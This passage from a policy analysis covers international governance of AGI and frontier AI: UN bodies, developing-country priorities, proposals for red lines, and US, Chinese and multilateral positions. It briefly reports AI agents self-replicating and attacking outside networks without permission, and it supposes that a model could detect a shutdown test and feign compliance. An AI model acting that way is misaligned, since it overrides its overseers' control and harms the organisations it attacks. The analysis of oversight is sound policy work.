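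The accusation of serving AI companies applies less well to the 2025 panel, whose members wanted licences, certification and perhaps inspections. AI Now does not accuse the industry of seeking these measures. However, one member, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and a sceptic could still object that strict licensing might protect large companies from smaller rivals.

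In a 2024 article, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they linked to twentieth-century eugenics. This history may explain why some wealthy people fund AGI research or worry about it. It can't show that the forecasts are wrong, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents were dangerous.

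Gebru and Torres have a more useful argument about engineering. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise it, engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system that developers advertise as able to act in any environment has no such conditions. This argument doesn't depend on timelines either, and the incident in July has made it stronger. The 2025 panel came surprisingly close to it when it wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the worst risks with high confidence. But Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, whereas the panel largely took the "transition" to AGI for granted and asked the UN to govern it.

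Much about AGI remains speculative, as critics say. But Bengio described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but the technology advances faster than the evidence accumulates. If they wait until the risk is no longer speculative, they may have little time left to build institutions.

### What most UN members have asked for

The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, including nearly all of Africa, and usually speaks at the UN together with China. In July 2026 it told the Global Dialogue that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It wanted permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary financing, fair access to data and infrastructure, and a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships.

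The Group of 77 had given a longer list in May, which included computing power, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), technology transfer on fair terms, AI that works in more languages, and a real voice in setting standards. In April it had complained that the plan for the Dialogue left out the proposed Global Fund on AI and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. None of the three statements mentions AGI or superintelligence.

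African participants in a 2025 dialogue made similar points, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They were short of computing power and trained people, AI worked poorly in their languages, and they wanted home-grown systems rather than dependence on foreign ones. They described inclusion as "existential", a word that AGI researchers usually keep for human extinction. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) adds a complaint about paying for this dependence twice. Developing countries may come to rely on foreign technology that companies trained on those countries' own data. (The South Centre is a policy organisation that developing countries run jointly.)

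Some of these requests conflict with proposals for controlling AGI. In its May statement, the Group of 77 objected to measures that restrict flows of technology. An AGI agency that limited who could buy advanced chips would restrict those flows. But the group also considered voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks, so it might well support binding rules on the leading companies if poorer countries got something in return.

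Shihana Mohamed argued in *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81* (2026) that "super intelligence" and killer robots had become a main focus of the September 2026 Assembly while women's rights were sidelined. By 26 September, 86 of 174 speakers had raised technology and AI, and 46 had raised human rights and gender. Mohamed also cited a 13% fall in funding for gender equality between 2023 and 2024, and a 28% fall for women's rights organisations.

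These figures show neglect, but they don't show that AI caused it. The funding fell before the UNCPGA panel had published anything, and a leader can raise both subjects in one speech. The attention also went to AI in general. Mohamed himself reports that the French president talked about independent, open-source models and the Chinese vice-president about the digital divide. "Super intelligence" came up so much largely because Trump wanted everyone to use it as the new name for AI.

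Staff time is a better example of what AGI could take away from other subjects. In April the Group of 77 asked the Dialogue's organisers to avoid simultaneous sessions because many of its delegations are small. A special session, treaty talks and a study of a new agency would all need the same few diplomats. AGI could also take money from other subjects. Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. This is only about 1% of the $258.7 billion in venture capital that AI firms raised in 2025, according to Mohamed's article. Even so, governments that struggle to finance such a fund may not want to pay for an AGI agency as well.

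Still, governments can discuss safety and development in the same meeting. Participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (Tan, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, in Chinese). This is a good reply to the claim that safety displaces development, but it also supports keeping AGI within the general discussion of AI.

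The 2025 AGI report addressed inequality. The panel warned that AGI controlled by a few countries or companies could lead to global monopolies and mass unemployment, and it wanted the proposed convention to share the benefits fairly. However, none of the report's four proposals is a fund for skills or computing power. A finance minister would probably prefer money next year to a share in the future benefits of a technology that others may own.

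### Could governments prohibit specific things instead?

Governments could avoid much of the argument over definitions by agreeing on red lines. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on these prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to have them in operation by then, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

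More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support the campaign. Bengio, Russell and Xue, who all served on the 2025 panel, were predictable signatories, but several sceptics also signed, including Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models alone will not lead to AGI; the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has predicted fairly modest economic gains from AI; and Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, although Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

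So people who disagree about AGI can agree on the need for prohibitions. Agreement was easier because the statement didn't specify what governments should prohibit. The campaign's website gives examples without endorsing any. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or having it generate sexual images of children. Others concern what AI systems do, such as replicating themselves without human permission. Several of these harms already exist. Third World Network reports that civil society groups have demanded a moratorium on social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, a list that overlaps with the campaign's examples. A list of red lines could therefore appeal to governments that have no interest in AGI.

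The campaign hoped that an Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would start treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, but it will almost certainly miss that deadline. On 23 November Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In September Trump had told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Treaty negotiations had not begun by September even on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the UN since 2014. That month ministers and UN officials were urging states to start negotiating, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

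The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which the campaign cites as a success, is a mixed precedent. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and the Assembly set out to write a treaty against it. But some governments insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, and the talks ended in a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Red lines on AI could fail in the same way if governments agree on the central case but not on how much else to prohibit.

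Verification may be even harder. The campaign wants an independent body modelled on the IAEA, and points out that the chemical weapons treaty's inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to that treaty. AI is probably more like biological weapons than chemical ones, since a trained model is a file that people can copy and hide.

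To verify the prohibition on self-replication, inspectors would have to establish that a model has not copied itself onto any computer without permission. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, and outsiders would know much less. Another of the campaign's example prohibitions covers systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Inspectors could switch a model off during a test, but a more capable model might recognise the test and allow a shutdown it would otherwise resist. Some of the wording is also vague. One prohibition covers AI that "significantly" improves itself without human authorisation, and it's unclear whether an engineer who approves AI-written code without understanding it has authorised the improvement.

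As with certification, inspectors would find it easier to check developers than models. They could check whether a company tested for dangerous abilities, kept records, reported escapes and isolated its agents properly. These are conditions on development rather than bans, and they rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI already has such a rule. Its safety framework, which the campaign quotes, requires it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. An outside inspector could check whether the company had followed the rule, but only if OpenAI or the US government gave the inspector access.

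## What do governments and the Secretary-General want?

Few governments have taken a position on AGI specifically, although most now talk about AI. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, said more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights. But Xinhua's summary of his speech gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for AI, and President Trump used "super intelligence" in much the same way. So we can't tell who wants a separate track by counting who used which term.

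| | Sees serious risks in advanced AI? | Wants AGI or frontier AI handled separately? | Wants the UN to lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| United States | To some extent | Frontier models, at home only | No |
| China | Increasingly | No | Yes, while building its own organisation |
| Signatories of the leaders' call on frontier AI | Yes | Frontier AI, not AGI | Possibly |
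| Group of 77 | Yes, but puts development first | No | Yes |

The Group of 77's priorities matter a great deal in the Assembly because the group's members have most of the votes. Before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

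### Guterres and the race to succeed him

In June 2023 António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. The Advisory Body he set up that autumn did not recommend one, and his requests have since become more modest.

Safety was one concern among many in Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 speeches on AI. In New Delhi in February, he argued that a few wealthy countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch. Opening the Geneva meeting, he said AI was advancing "at runaway speed" and named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Tanner and colleagues add that he asked for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries,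 and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, he warned that AI could widen global inequality, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

He was more specific on 22 September, the day after the Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control. He asked governments to work towards a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's account of the debate. Such a framework could be much less than a treaty. The US standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary guide with the same name in 2023.

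Guterres said in Barbados in November that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica. He wanted the world to agree on oversight within a year, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). His term ends on 31 December.

It isn't clear who will take over the campaign. On 4 December the Security Council was still considering eight candidates and had not agreed on a successor, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who runs the UN's trade and development body, led the tenth straw poll on 30 November with 11 votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the votes against her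 came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana came next with eight favourable votes each, one short of the required nine.

AI has come up in the campaign for Secretary-General. In September one candidate wanted governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In November María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, said the world was responding too slowly and should speed up its discussion of rules, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti.

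*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the selection of the next Secretary-General critical. It probably is critical for the UN's agenda, since a Secretary-General can appoint advisers, host summits and keep raising a subject, as Guterres did. It matters less for creating a treaty or an agency, which only governments can do. A candidate who campaigned hard for international control of AI would risk an American veto.

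### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. This was a big change from March 2024, when American diplomats under President Biden led the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated, not to the Panel.

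The American representative objected to the Panel and the Dialogue on grounds of sovereignty, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

These are reasonable worries about an AGI agency. Global rules on frontier AI would mainly target American companies, but if the Assembly wrote them, the United States would have only one of 193 votes. Most of the other voters have no frontier developers, so strict rules would affect them little. Inspectors might also learn things about American models that rival governments want to know. But these worries apply much less to the Scientific Panel, because it can't recommend policy. And if AI agents can break into other organisations'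 networks without human direction, some AI risks surely belong under peace and security, which the representative named as a core mission.

Trump's September 2026 speech was less dismissive of risk than its best-known lines suggest. He rejected a "globalist scheme", but also said the United States would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua. He used the word "superintelligence" but did not endorse the idea that it needs separate rules.

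But his administration does treat the most capable models separately at home. An executive order he signed in June set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", Tanner and colleagues report. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. This arrangement might well not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was using it only internally.

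The United States also cooperates with other countries on AI when it can choose the group. In June, 34 countries joined it in a statement favouring growth through AI. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, has 24 signatories. But at the Global Dialogue, the US took part only at working level, and its speaker talked about adoption and economic growth. So the main American objections are to the venue and to binding rules, and calling the subject AGI or frontier AI would not remove them.

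### China

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2023, its Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 again favours UN-centred regulation, along with more open-source cooperation for developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). China usually puts development first in these proposals. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations.

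China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the organisation's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate more deeply on innovation. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance.

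The published descriptions of these initiatives do not single out AGI. An organisation for sharing innovation is also very different from one that would inspect Chinese laboratories.

Chinese warnings about the risks have become stronger, though. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that people already struggle to constrain frontier models. It also raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and said this might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. This is close to what the 2025 panel feared. But the essay is not a negotiating position, and China has not asked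 for a special session.

Critics suspect that China mainly wants influence. Tanner and colleagues think it wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. Mills writes that Beijing is exploiting the absence of many developing countries from the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These suspicions are probably largely right. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and countries that build on them may come to depend on Chinese technology. But China's complaint can be correct even if its reasons for raising it are selfish. Many developing countries had no part in those initiatives, and relying on American companies would also make them dependent.

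A bigger problem for AGI governance is that open models are hard to control. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and try to remove its safeguards, and no international agency could recall it. If China's leaders came to share the fears in *Qiushi*, they might have to give up some of the open-source cooperation that makes their proposals attractive to poorer countries.

### The leaders' call on frontier models

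The governments that came closest to the 2025 panel's proposals avoided the term "AGI". On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders and foreign ministers. They referred to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and made three requests:

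- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators would get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

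The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these countries belong to the Group of 77, so at least some developing countries are willing to go further on frontier AI than the group does in its joint statements. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent.

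The proposed institution would do some of what the 2025 panel wanted from an AGI agency, without having to decide whether a system was AGI. It would need to know when a model had crossed a threshold, so the request for incident reports is important. Like the panel's proposed observatory, it would depend on companies for this information. The leaders didn't say what the thresholds should be, who would measure them, or what states should do once they had convened. They also chose the cautious verb "explore", and they addressed UN members without saying that the institution should belong to the UN.

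Some leaders who had not signed had other priorities. Brazil's President Lula told the Assembly that technology companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua. Lula seems to favor the UN more than many of the signatories do, but he was talking about regulating big technology companies as well as AI. President Macron wanted each region to have its own models and be able to audit those of others, and said France intended to compete in frontier AI. President Lee of South Korea was more worried that AI's benefits would be shared unevenly.

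### The November vote in the Assembly

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), based on a UN press release, lists 47 abstentions, while Russian reports list 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

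The draft was fairly mild. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, it supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue after their first year and affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the discussion of AI. It also covers technology transfer, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the digital divide. Like the 2025 resolution that created those two bodies, it leaves out military AI. None of these accounts mentions a provision on AGI, loss of control or a new agency.

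Mills probably reads too much into the vote in seeing it as evidence of a deep split over who has the authority to make rules for AI, because many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks on it had begun, EconoTimes reports. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the substance of the text, which it thought favoured particular technologies and approaches.

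Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his team had removed the most contentious passages after other delegations complained about parallel negotiations and too much emphasis on open-source technology, according to RAPSI. He said the remaining opponents did not want to prioritise developing countries or express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because Norway and Canada opposed this text even though they had asked UN members two months earlier to explore a new institution for frontier AI, a much stronger proposal. They may have distrusted the sponsor, or thought the draft would interfere with bodies that already had mandates. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked the committee to respect those mandates. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue.

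The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December and will probably adopt it, since the same countries will be voting. But the vote so far is a bad sign for anyone who wants a special session on AGI. Seventy-nine votes were enough because abstentions don't count towards the total, whereas a request for a special session needs the support of 97 members, more than Russia could get for a text that required very little of anyone.

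### The Security Council and the Paris Declaration

Governments have also taken up frontier AI in the Security Council, which met on 23 September to discuss AI and international security. Unlike the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the Council can deal with military AI. It returned to related matters in November, when, according to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told its members that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack. Because the United States and China can veto the Council's resolutions, it is a safer forum for them than the Assembly, but it is also unlikely to impose anything on either of them.

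France went further by involving AI companies. On 9 November, nine governments and nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, so both the developer of the agents that attacked in July and their main outside victim signed.

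The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misalignment and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers committed to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This last commitment covers models that a company does not plan to release, which the American arrangement leaves out.

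The declaration refers to the Security Council meeting and the leaders' call, but it does not mention AGI or give the UN a new job. It is also more cautious about institutions than the call was. Five of the nine governments had asked in September for states to explore an institution with a role in verification. In Paris they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. The list of companies does not include Google, Meta or any of the Chinese developers. The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The United States, the government best placed to penalize OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, did not sign.
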